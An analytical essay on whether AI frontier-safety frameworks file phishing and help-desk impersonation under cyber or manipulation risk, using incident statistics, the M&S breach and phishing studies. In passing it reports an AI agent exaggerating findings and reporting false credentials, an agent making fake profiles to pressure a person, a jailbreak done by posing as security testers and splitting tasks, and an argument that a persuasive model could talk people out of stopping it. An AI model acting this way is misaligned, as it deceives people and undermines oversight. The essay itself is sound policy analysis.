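Google's reports on its models follow the same division. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate chapters on cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, each with its own account of the threats, comparison with the critical level, outside testing and conclusions. The comparison with the critical level takes up about eleven pages for manipulation and about two for cyber, so the separate category has not led Google to neglect manipulation.

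The later part of the report, on safeguards against misuse, covers the risk categories less evenly. Google describes how well its safeguards cover cyber and weapons-related requests and how well they resist attempts to bypass them, but includes no section on manipulation. This may be because the framework calls for safeguards mainly when a model reaches a critical level. Still, Google can test whether its cyber safeguards stop requests for help with phishing if it classes phishing as a cyber matter, whereas this part of the report has no obvious place for that test if phishing is classed as manipulation.

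Earlier findings for Gemini 3 Pro show how little cyber and manipulation results have in common. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro before it, reached Google's cyber alert threshold but did not give attackers enough uplift to reach the critical level. The cyber finding for Gemini 3 Pro is therefore about how close the model was to giving dangerous help, while the manipulation finding is about how often people changed their minds compared with people who read cards.

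Both findings could be correct without settling whether Gemini 3 Pro could talk its way past a help desk. The manipulation studies didn't include anything like that. The cyber finding would cover this ability only if Google's evaluators had considered deception when they judged how much the model helps attackers.

### The EU code's definitions

The EU code defines both risks at a larger scale than a single break-in. In Appendix 1 of the chapter, cyber offence means risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might contribute by making such attacks much easier for malicious people to attempt, or by greatly increasing their potential impact. The European Commission's examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, "operational use" and attack scaling. The first two are clearly technical, but the other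 two are vague enough to include a model that makes phone calls for an attacker.

The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps someone deliberately distort what people do or believe, where the targets are either large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". This can be done through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises conversations with several exchanges and people who can't reasonably tell that someone is influencing them, which fits the help-desk call rather well. But it also mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and a worker who resets passwords doesn't seem to be the kind of target it is meant to cover.

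The code separates the two risks but does not assign each capability to only one of them. Another part of the appendix lists 14 kinds of model capability that could be sources of risk, with separate entries for "offensive cyber capabilities" and "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive". The list is not exhaustive, and it does not tie either entry to a particular risk. The glossary defines a source of risk as a factor that might give rise to risk "alone or in combination with other factors".

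One capability can therefore contribute to several risks. The code, for example, lists deception both as a means of harmful manipulation and as a possible source of loss of control over a model. A developer could also treat deception as a source of cyber risk. It would keep its separate manipulation category for influence campaigns, and its cyber assessment would also use evaluators' findings about the model's ability to deceive people.

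This seems better than giving every ability to a single team, but the code permits the connection without stating it. Deception does not appear in the definition of cyber offence, so a developer working from the definition alone could easily miss the connection.

### Where the help-desk call belongs

Deception used in an intrusion resembles manipulation in two of the four ways that hacking and manipulation differ, and resembles hacking in the other two. The ability used in the help-desk call is close to manipulation, and evaluators would need people, or at least convincing stand-ins for them, to measure it. But the harm is the theft of a database, and the defences, such as those Okta recommends, are mostly the work of a security department. Better public debate or media literacy would do little to stop the call.

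Google's argument about speed also doesn't apply to phishing. Google expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly, which makes sense if a campaign has to change people's beliefs over many conversations. But a deceived worker can reset a password for an intruder within minutes, and the intruder may have copied the database by the end of the day. So, at least for harm and defence, the reasons for treating influence campaigns separately from hacking are also reasons for treating phishing as part of hacking.

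Neither a single call to the payroll company nor a single exploit against its server would meet any of the four definitions, because Google's levels describe what a model can do and the harm has to be severe. A fairer test than a single call would be a model that can reliably deceive help desks at hospitals and electricity companies, and that many attackers could use at once.

| Definition | Would that model meet it? |
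|---|---|
| Google's manipulation level | Doubtful. Google would have to count help desks as a high-stakes context and a password reset as a substantial change in behaviour |
| Google's cyber level | Yes, if its help with high-impact attacks added enough expected harm |
| EU code, harmful manipulation | Doubtful. Help-desk staff are not obviously a large population or high-stakes decision-makers |
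| EU code, cyber offence | Probably, because it could make large-scale attacks much easier, though "sophisticated" leaves room for argument |

Google's manipulation level may not cover this case, mainly because the worker only believes for a few minutes that a stranger is a colleague and then does a routine part of the job. On a generous reading, a model that could do this at thousands of organisations would be changing behaviour systematically. But the wording also requires the change to come from interactions with the model. If a human criminal reads out a script that the model wrote, the worker never interacts with the model, even though the result is the same.

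Ordinary thefts would fall below both of Google's levels. In April 2026, Google introduced a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. So far it has set these levels for weapons and misaligned AI, but not for cyber or manipulation. A model that helped criminals redirect the wages of a few hundred employees might therefore do real damage without reaching any level Google has set.

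The best reply is that the help-desk call belongs in the cyber category. Google's cyber domain covers assistance with preparing or carrying out an attack, which includes writing the caller's script. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes its cyber evaluation framework as covering every phase of an attack. On this reading, there is no gap between Google's categories, because phishing falls under cyber and the manipulation category can focus on changes in belief unrelated to breaking into systems.

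I think this reply is a successful defence of a separate category. But accepting it means dropping the claim that all deception belongs there, and so agreeing with the kill chain argument about where phishing should go. People who favour separate categories can accept this fairly easily, because their case was always strongest for influence campaigns.

The reply depends on broad wording, which not every company uses. Amazon's cyber threshold is narrower and would leave phishing uncovered even if the company added a manipulation threshold like Google's. Broad wording also makes it harder to show that a model is below a threshold. If any help with an attack counts towards Google's cyber level, exploit tests alone can't show that a model is below it, because the model might also help by deceiving people. This matters especially because Google accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of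 its levels.

Google could remove most of the uncertainty by adding a sentence to specify that its cyber domain includes social engineering when it is part of an attack. It could then state in its model reports which cyber tests required the model to deceive someone and how the model performed on them. If none did, readers would at least know that the cyber finding covered only the technical parts of an attack.

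## The case for handling persuasion outside capability thresholds

Google and the EU code both treat manipulation as something companies can usefully assess before releasing a model. OpenAI has argued since April 2025 that such tests are mostly the wrong way to address the risk. In its view, the danger comes from how people use a persuasive model, so it is better for companies to set usage rules, watch for people who break them and close their accounts.

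A password-reset email to the help desk shows the appeal of handling persuasion outside capability thresholds. The same polite request can be harmless if a locked-out employee sends it and part of a crime if an intruder does. Any model good enough to sell can write it. Training the model to refuse would mostly inconvenience people who have forgotten their passwords, and testing how well it writes such emails does little to predict who will send them. Someone monitoring the account can see, for instance, that one customer has asked for the same email in the names of two hundred different employees.

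Some evidence suggests that monitoring works. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains why Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Each request in a hacking campaign can look innocent, and Anthropic reports that it caught several attacks made through compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests over time.

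A company can also learn what to worry about from real misuse. Anthropic (2026), in a threat intelligence report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, finds the risk more pronounced across the whole kill chain, where attackers can work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. It notes that many commentators focus instead on AI-written exploits.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, quotes an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI who found the company's choice reasonable and said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. In research at Cornell and MIT, for example, conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A threshold would have to flag models that help fraudsters without flagging models that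 help people in this way, which would be difficult because the same model might do both.

### From "persuasion" to "harmful manipulation"

OpenAI used to apply capability thresholds to persuasion, which it now argues against. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in each category, and could release a model only if every rating, after safeguards, was medium or below.

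The persuasion levels depended on what kind of human effort the model could replace at almost no cost. A model rated low was about as persuasive as a poor article, and one rated medium was about as persuasive as a typical opinion piece or a chat with a stranger. A model rated high would match a "country-wide change agent", and one rated critical could get almost anyone to act against their own interest.

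OpenAI put its tests of deception and social engineering in this category. It mentioned scams and spear phishing at the medium level, where it compared the model to a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. A model could therefore be as skilled as an ordinary fraudster and still be fit for release.

OpenAI also mentioned phishing once under cybersecurity, as one of the known methods that less skilled attackers might use more productively with a model's help. It acknowledged that non-programming tasks are a sizable bottleneck for attackers, but rated help with them low, partly because the skills involved aren't very specialised.

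In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the measures that would replace it: the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI also cites its work with C2PA, which sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject.

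Nearly all of these measures concern politics and public information. A ban on lobbying doesn't stop a caller from trying to get a password, and a record of where a file came from won't help someone answering a live call. Investigators could catch a phishing gang, but OpenAI's example of their work is influence operations.

OpenAI did not move social engineering to the cybersecurity category when it removed persuasion. The term appears only in the definition of Long-range Autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI specifies that this includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". But it studies Long-range Autonomy only as a research category and has set no thresholds for it. OpenAI evidently knew that a complete attack might involve deceiving someone, and put this in a part of the framework that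 it doesn't use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026, as "harmful manipulation", in its Frontier Governance Framework. It published that document for regulators and said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), so it seems to have restored persuasion more to comply with regulation than because it had changed its mind. In the new framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risk categories, but not yet for manipulation.

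| Document | Levels for cyber | Levels for persuasion or manipulation | Where social engineering appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Four | Four | Under persuasion |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Two | None, and no category | Under Long-range Autonomy, which has no levels |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Three | None, but a category | In neither the cyber tiers nor the definition of manipulation |

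### Where help with phishing falls now

The harmful manipulation category is a poor fit for persuasion used in cyberattacks. OpenAI refers to "the strategic distortion of human behavior", which could cover a deceived help-desk worker, but its examples are all political, and it doesn't include the high-stakes decision-makers whom the EU code mentions.

The cyber tiers fit better, with some stretching. Tier 1 includes material technical assistance to active operations that use known attack methods. Phishing is a known method, though help with writing a phone script doesn't fit easily under "technical". A model reaches Tier 2 if it substantially helps small organisations by removing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and one of OpenAI's examples is increasing the volume of existing attacks. A model that could phone thousands of help desks and regularly obtain working passwords might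 well qualify. The case would be stronger if it could also carry out the rest of the theft, since the tier refers to automating whole operations.

This reading puts phishing under cyber, as the attack frameworks do, but it is only an inference. An evaluator could reasonably take the tiers to be about exploits, because most of the examples of advanced ability involve finding and exploiting flaws.

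OpenAI could settle the matter in its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, from August 2026, lists changes such as stronger monitoring during development and earlier safeguards, but none that address persuasion or social engineering.

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021), and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails.

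Most of the reaction at the time was about politics and disinformation, and none of the three experts cited here brought up phishing. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, spoke to Goldman and Kahn and described the change more than he criticised it. He thought persuasion might become an issue for society and regulators, or part of OpenAI's existing guidelines on development and use, and that the effect on areas like politics was still unclear. The other two were harsher. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models got closer to it.

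The most detailed criticism came from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He could find only one technical reason for the removal, the last criterion, which requires harm to be immediate or irremediable. He has some sympathy for it, because people can cope with a harm that they can address after it starts. But a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything could also convince them not to stop it, so damage that is reversible in theory might be permanent in practice. It could even persuade people that it wasn't especially persuasive. Mowshowitz therefore wants OpenAI to track the ability long before it becomes dangerous.

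This is a good objection to relying on society to correct the damage, but it applies to a model far more persuasive than a help-desk fraudster needs. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI can deal with medium-level persuasion elsewhere, and OpenAI had put spear phishing at that level. Because his argument concerns a superhuman persuader, someone could agree with all of it and still leave fraud against the payroll company's help desk out of the framework.

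A simpler argument for including the help desk is that phishing fits OpenAI's own criteria quite well when it is part of an intrusion. It is as plausible a way into a hospital group as an exploit, the harm that follows can be just as severe, and the theft of bank details can't be undone. Measuring this ability is harder than running an exploit on a practice machine, but Google DeepMind has run large studies of manipulation, and the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes an evaluation of persuasion.

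"Net new" is the difficult criterion, because criminals were making these calls long before 2021. But OpenAI asks whether the same kind of attacker could have achieved the outcome at the same scale and cost. A fraudster with a few accomplices couldn't call every hospital in a country in one afternoon, but one with a good enough model perhaps could. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets a very high bar for severity, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most phishing falls far short of that, but so does most hacking, which OpenAI tracks because of the worst cases.

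So the criteria give OpenAI a better reason for leaving out influence campaigns, whose effects may build slowly, than for leaving out phishing.

### Monitoring as a safeguard

The argument for monitoring also doesn't require OpenAI to give up thresholds, because in the Preparedness Framework monitoring is one of the safeguards a threshold can trigger. OpenAI describes three ways to show that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a highly capable model: they can't get past its refusals, monitors will catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access.

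OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests ways to check monitoring, such as having testers try to evade each detector or see how many accounts they can open before anyone notices. Because persuasion is outside the framework, it does not require OpenAI to produce this evidence for phishing. If monitoring is the best defence against phishing, that seems a reason to hold it to the same standard there.

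The speed of monitoring needs checking, because closing a caller's account doesn't reverse a password reset the help desk has already made. Monitors would have to spot the caller's preparation or interrupt the call.

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were off for almost a year on traffic from the outside workers who give feedback on Anthropic's models. The setting that turned them off also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. The traffic covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse.

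Usage rules are also written for cases where a user breaks them. It is not obvious that a user did so in a UK cybersecurity test described by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 made fake profiles to pressure a person overseeing a software project.

### Anthropic's arrangement

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion or cyber. Of its four thresholds, two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one is for automated research. The policy discusses manipulation as something a misaligned model might do to its users or to the people assessing it, but never as help it might give a criminal. Anthropic limits the policy to the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research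 on societal impacts.

This supports the security blogger's reading that cyber has no formal threat model under the policy. The blogger also finds that the August 2026 Risk Report, which Anthropic published under that policy, has no chapter or rating for cyber, even though cyber incidents and abilities explain more of the report's changes than anything else. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also finds cyber missing from the core threat models. He understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

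The blogger's reading doesn't hold for all of Anthropic's policies, however. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported in December that the company had set out how it would comply with California's new law. In its own summary of that plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic says it has a system of tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for sabotage by AI and for loss of control. The list does not include manipulation, and neither document has an obvious place for persuasion.

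Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 may be the best evidence that a company can handle a dangerous ability without a formal threshold. According to the blogger, tests before release showed a big advance in hacking. Although no threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to, Anthropic published the evidence, restricted Mythos 5 to invited organisations and gave the public Fable 5, which has the same weights but more classifiers to block harmful requests.

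But Anthropic knew to be careful because it had tested the model. A company could treat persuasion the same way and use its judgement instead of a threshold, as long as someone first tested whether the model could talk people into giving access. OpenAI's version of the position is riskier because it largely drops testing as well as the threshold.

### Models that nobody can monitor

Monitoring also depends on the developer seeing how people use the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately. The developer can't see the requests or close an account, and users can train the model to stop refusing. The licence may still forbid fraud, but that won't deter someone already planning a theft. The developer therefore has to take any measures against persuasion before publication, and testing is the main way to find out whether any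 are needed.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, publishing a model's weights can call for a new assessment of the capabilities the framework tracks, and evaluators may need to train the model further to see what an attacker could get out of it. Neither requirement covers persuasion. OpenAI could therefore follow the framework and still publish the weights of a model that is very good at telephone fraud, provided that the model showed no alarming capabilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

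A defender of OpenAI's position might argue that the developer could do little about a bad result. The ability to sound like a colleague is probably hard to remove from a model that writes well, and holding one model back achieves little if a similar one is already public. The blogger thinks that the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. The most useful defences may also be those the target can adopt, since Okta's advice to stop front-line workers from resetting passwords works whichever model the caller uses.

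These are fair points about how much a developer can achieve, but the result is still useful. A developer could delay publication while it warned companies that run help desks, or offer the model only through a service it can monitor. It would also need the result for any safety case, which for an open-weight model has to rest mainly on the model's inability to cause harm.

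## How often real intrusions depend on deceiving a person

How much a developer misses by leaving deception out of its cyber tests depends partly on how often real intruders use it. If they rarely deceive people, or could nearly always exploit a software flaw instead, exploit tests cover most of the danger. But if deception is common against organisations that are otherwise hard to break into, exploit tests could miss the most likely way into a well-run hospital or electricity operator.

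### What the incident reports count

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, based *M-Trends 2026* on more than 500,000 hours of investigations it carried out in 2025. The report's percentages cover only cases where investigators could identify how the attacker first got in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers, on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches over roughly a year ending in autumn 2025.

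| Way in | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 32% | 6% | 31% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% | 13% |
| Phishing by email | 6% | 15% | 16% for phishing, 6% for pretexting |
| Phishing by voice | 11% | 23% | No separate figure |

The reports agree closely on exploits but categorize deception differently. Mandiant separates email from voice because a live caller can steer the conversation and is harder for automatic filters to stop. Verizon separates pretexting, which means winning someone's trust with an invented scenario, often by phone, as the intruder who calls the payroll company's help desk does. If no breach falls into both of Verizon's deception categories, deception was the way in for 22% of its breaches, compared with 17% for Mandiant's email and voice cases together.

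Verizon counts only cases in which someone definitely obtained data, while Mandiant counts intrusions whether or not the attacker took anything. Verizon's figures for how attackers got in also leave out employees' mistakes and deliberate misuse, whereas Mandiant has a category for insiders.

Mandiant's 17% is probably too low as a measure of deception, because several of its other categories can hide it:

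- **Stolen credentials (9%).** These are usually cases in which the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with a valid password. SANS Institute's *Tackling modern human risks in cybersecurity* reports, from the 2024 edition of Verizon's study, that phishing accounts for a huge share of credential theft but that Verizon's team often can't prove where the attackers got the passwords.
- **Prior compromise (10%).** One criminal group takes over access that another has already gained, sometimes by tricking a user.
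- **Web compromise (8%).** This includes malicious advertisements and search results, which often have to fool someone.
- **Insiders (6%).** Most were North Korean IT workers who had got jobs under false or stolen identities, so the person they deceived was presumably a recruiter.

Adding all four categories to the 17% gives 50%, which is certainly too high, since some passwords come from leaked databases and some insiders take bribes. But even 17%, about one intrusion in six, is hard to call rare.

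Verizon also finds a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but that figure includes mistakes that involve no deception, such as a worker emailing a spreadsheet to the wrong address. In DomainTools' breakdown of the equivalent figure from the 2025 edition, credential abuse appeared in 32% of breaches, social engineering in 23% and errors in 14%.

Even the ranking depends on whose cases one counts. IBM's 2025 study of breach costs ranks phishing first, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity*.

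### How the balance has changed

Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's summary of the findings, attributes the fall to better automated email controls and attackers' move to voice calls. Mandiant refined its phishing categories for this edition, so comparisons with earlier years are a little rough, but it reports a noticeable rise in phishing by voice and messaging app. Stolen credentials fell from 16% to 9% in a year.

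The big change in Verizon's data was in exploits, which rose from 20% to 31% between the 2025 and 2026 editions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Phishing stayed at 16%. Credential abuse is no longer first, but part of its fall may reflect a change in categories. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon separated pretexting from credential misuse in the 2026 edition.

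Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the breaches happened before the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws, so AI probably doesn't explain the rise in exploits. Verizon attributes the rise to slow repair. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of those they had in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

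The 2026 surge will probably push the share for exploits higher, at least for a while, because organisations that couldn't keep up with the old number of flaws now have more to fix. This would make deception look less important even if attackers deceived just as many people. Suppose 100 intrusions were divided as in Mandiant's figures, with 32 by exploit and 17 by phishing. If the intrusions by exploit doubled and nothing else changed, the total would rise to 132, and the 17 phishing intrusions would drop from 17% of the total to just under 13%.

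In the longer run, the surge could have the opposite effect, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. An organisation that did this well would leave attackers with fewer technical ways in. It is hard to guess how far this will go. Kutscher puts the average time to exploitation at about minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically use a flaw a week before the manufacturer releases a fix, and installing updates promptly doesn't help during that week.

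AI is also reducing the work it takes to deceive a person. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) describes a phishing page that an attacker could have built with a few AI prompts and no code.

### Marks & Spencer

On 17 April 2025 an attacker got into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer through what its chairman, Archie Norman, described to MPs as "sophisticated impersonation" (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said the attacker had come with the details of the person they were impersonating, rather than just asking for a new password. The entry also partly involved a third party. M&S discovered the intrusion two days later and shut down many of its own systems to contain it.

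Norman didn't say who had been fooled, and press accounts differ. Claims Journal (2025), citing the technology site BleepingComputer, reported that the attackers posed as employees and persuaded the IT help desks of M&S and another retailer, Co-op, to reset passwords. King's College London's *How M&S responds to its cyber attack could have a serious impact* says that a contractor's support desk did the reset, which gave the attackers access to an administrator's account. But SC Media's *Third-party breach reportedly facilitated M&S hack* relays a Reuters source's claim that the attackers used the M&S logins of at least two employees of a contractor, Tata Consultancy Services.

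These accounts may all describe parts of the same attack. Someone compiling statistics could reasonably record it as phishing, stolen credentials or a third-party compromise, and only "phishing" would indicate that someone was deceived.

Marks & Spencer's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show that adjusted profit before tax fell after the attack from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, even with a £100 million insurance payment. Without that payment, the fall would have been about £310 million, close to Norman's estimate of £300 million in lost profit, though other things also affected the year's trading. The company recorded a further £131.3 million of incident-related costs, which it excludes from adjusted profit. The two amounts total roughly £440 million, somewhat over half of the $1 billion in losses from one incident that OpenAI counts as severe harm.

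Norman seemed to think that getting in was the easier part for the attackers. About 50,000 people, including contractors, work on M&S's systems, and an attacker needs to succeed with only one of them. M&S had two-factor login, but the impersonation got the attackers past it. The close connections between the company's old and new systems hurt it most, because they made it difficult to seal off the part that the attackers had reached. Spreading through those systems was presumably technical work, and Norman believed that DragonForce, a ransomware operation, had taken part.

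It is less clear whether the attackers had another way in. Norman denied that M&S had left a back door open, and none of these accounts identifies a software flaw the attackers could have used instead. If the Reuters source is right, the contractor's logins were a second route. A stricter help desk might have stopped the attack or only changed how it began.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

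The attackers in the second case seem not to have needed to deceive anyone at the organisations they broke into. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, detected in mid-September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded.

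Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target's systems, finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and using it to get in. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Once inside, Claude collected credentials and tested which other systems accepted them. At one technology company, it also searched databases and sorted what it found by its value to an intelligence service.

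The operators deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences, and by breaking the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic calls this a kind of "social engineering", but it got round a model's safeguards without deceiving the target's staff.

The hard step seems to have been finding a usable flaw and exploiting it reliably. The group relied mostly on open-source security tools, so it didn't need especially advanced software of its own. But it had to check Claude's work, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have become far better at technical work since that 2025 campaign, so a similar one today would probably have this problem less often.

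Anthropic doesn't say why most of the attempted intrusions failed, or whether the group tried phishing. Phishing was surely possible in principle, since the spies Lockheed Martin caught in 2009 emailed their exploits to their victims. So the failures are some evidence about how well those organisations had protected their software, but almost none about how their help desks would have handled a convincing caller.

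The campaign is evidence against the view that intrusion depends mainly on deception. A model that could write exploits but couldn't fool anyone would still have been useful to this group. But this doesn't mean cyber testing can leave out deception, because the M&S attackers began by deceiving someone, a step this group could skip.

### Attackers change routes

A method's share of incidents depends on how often attackers try it and how often it works. Investigators see few of the failures, so they can't separate the two using the share alone. Attackers also have good reason to take the easiest route. The payroll company's intruder doesn't need to phone anyone while the remote-access server has an unpatched flaw, and the theft will be recorded as an exploit. If the company fixes the flaw, the same intruder may call the help desk instead. The share for voice phishing would then rise even though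 the help desk was no easier to fool than before.

The clearest sign that attackers rely on deceiving people is their move from email to voice phishing. Filters made email phishing harder, so attackers turned to phone calls, which filters can't easily block. Email phishing's falling share of intrusions therefore didn't mean that people had become hard to deceive.

Mandiant's cloud cases suggest that the same thing happens between the technical and human routes. Across all its investigations, exploits are almost three times as common as voice phishing, but in cloud cases voice phishing is almost four times as common as exploits. One likely reason is that when a company uses cloud software, the provider handles much of the maintenance and the company has fewer machines of its own with flaws to exploit, but its employees still have accounts and someone still has to reset their passwords.

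Verizon's figures also vary by industry. Exploits led phishing by 42% to 9% in retail, but only by 22% to 20% in finance and insurance. Verizon warns that different reporting rules and sample sizes can produce such differences. Neither report groups victims by how well they had defended themselves, so the figures can't establish whether attackers turn to deception more often in finance because technical defences there are better.

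These comparisons are between different groups of victims, so they are weaker evidence than watching the same attackers change their method after a defender blocks them. They still show that a low share for phishing does not by itself imply a low risk from it. A high share does not by itself imply a high risk either, because if a company made its help desk impossible to fool, some attackers would look for a software flaw instead, and in 2026 they would have many to choose from.

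Nearly all of these figures describe human attackers. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Voice phishing's current share depends partly on the cost of human callers, so cheaper AI callers could raise it without being any more persuasive.

### Logins that resist phishing

Deceiving employees would matter less if companies could block it, and newer login methods do block some of it. A deceived employee can read a password or one-time code to a caller, or type it into a fake website. A passkey or hardware security key holds a secret that the employee never sees, and it responds only to the genuine site's address, so a fake page gets nothing the attacker can reuse.

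Many organisations haven't properly set up even ordinary multi-factor authentication (MFA). Verizon found that only 23% of third-party suppliers with missing or badly configured MFA on their cloud accounts had completely fixed the problem.

Where companies adopt stronger logins, deception remains possible at other points. Employees lose their security keys and replace their phones, so someone must be able to restore their access. The callers Okta tracked exploited this process to register their own devices. If an intruder can talk a help desk into registering a new security key, the intruder gets a login as good as the employee's.

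An attacker can also exploit the access an employee has after logging in properly. Websites keep people logged in with small pieces of data called session cookies and tokens, and Kutscher reports that attackers steal these to get round standard defences. In a campaign that ran through the first half of 2025, callers persuaded employees to authorise a doctored version of a legitimate business application, which gave it access to their organisations' data. A passkey would do little to stop this, because the employee really does log in and grant the permission.

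Some deceptions involve no attack on the login. A payroll employee can send the database to someone they wrongly trust. In a technique called ClickFix, which dozens of groups used in 2025, attackers use a web page to persuade users to run malicious commands on their own computers, supposedly to fix a fault. The North Korean IT workers presumably received valid logins from their employers. They typically went undetected for about four months.

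Stronger logins work best against mass phishing for passwords. They do much less against an attacker who patiently talks to someone with the authority to make an exception. An evaluator would also learn least about this second kind of deception by grading a model's phishing emails.

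## What experiments show about AI systems that deceive people to gain access

Most experiments on AI and social engineering grade phishing emails, because emails are cheap to send and clicks are easy to count. This focus would matter less if skill at deceiving people and skill at hacking always went together, because a developer could then infer a model's skill at phishing from its exploit tests. Checking that inference requires measuring how well the same models deceive people and perform on technical tests.

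### Clicks on phishing emails

In 2023, AI-written phishing emails were still less effective than the best human-written ones. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports that 30–44% of recipients clicked a link in emails that GPT wrote, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for exploiting readers' habits and biases. Generic phishing emails got clicks from 19–28% of recipients.

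By 2024, AI seemed to be as good as human experts at writing phishing emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly split them into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary spam email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched, wrote and sent by itself, and 56% when a person could correct the tool's work.

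This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the tool matches human experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so with a result of 54%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The human experts' rate had also fallen since 2023, presumably because the participants and emails were different. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the tool looked up each person online and wrote to them about their own work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures in a journal and isn't a second trial.

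In a much larger trial, the human writer did far better than the AI. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) targeted a German university's 7,741 employees as part of its security training. It compared personalised emails with generic ones, and AI-written emails with human-written ones.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
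| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10%) |
| Personalised, by a person | 99 | 24 (24%) |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 (4%) |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4%) |

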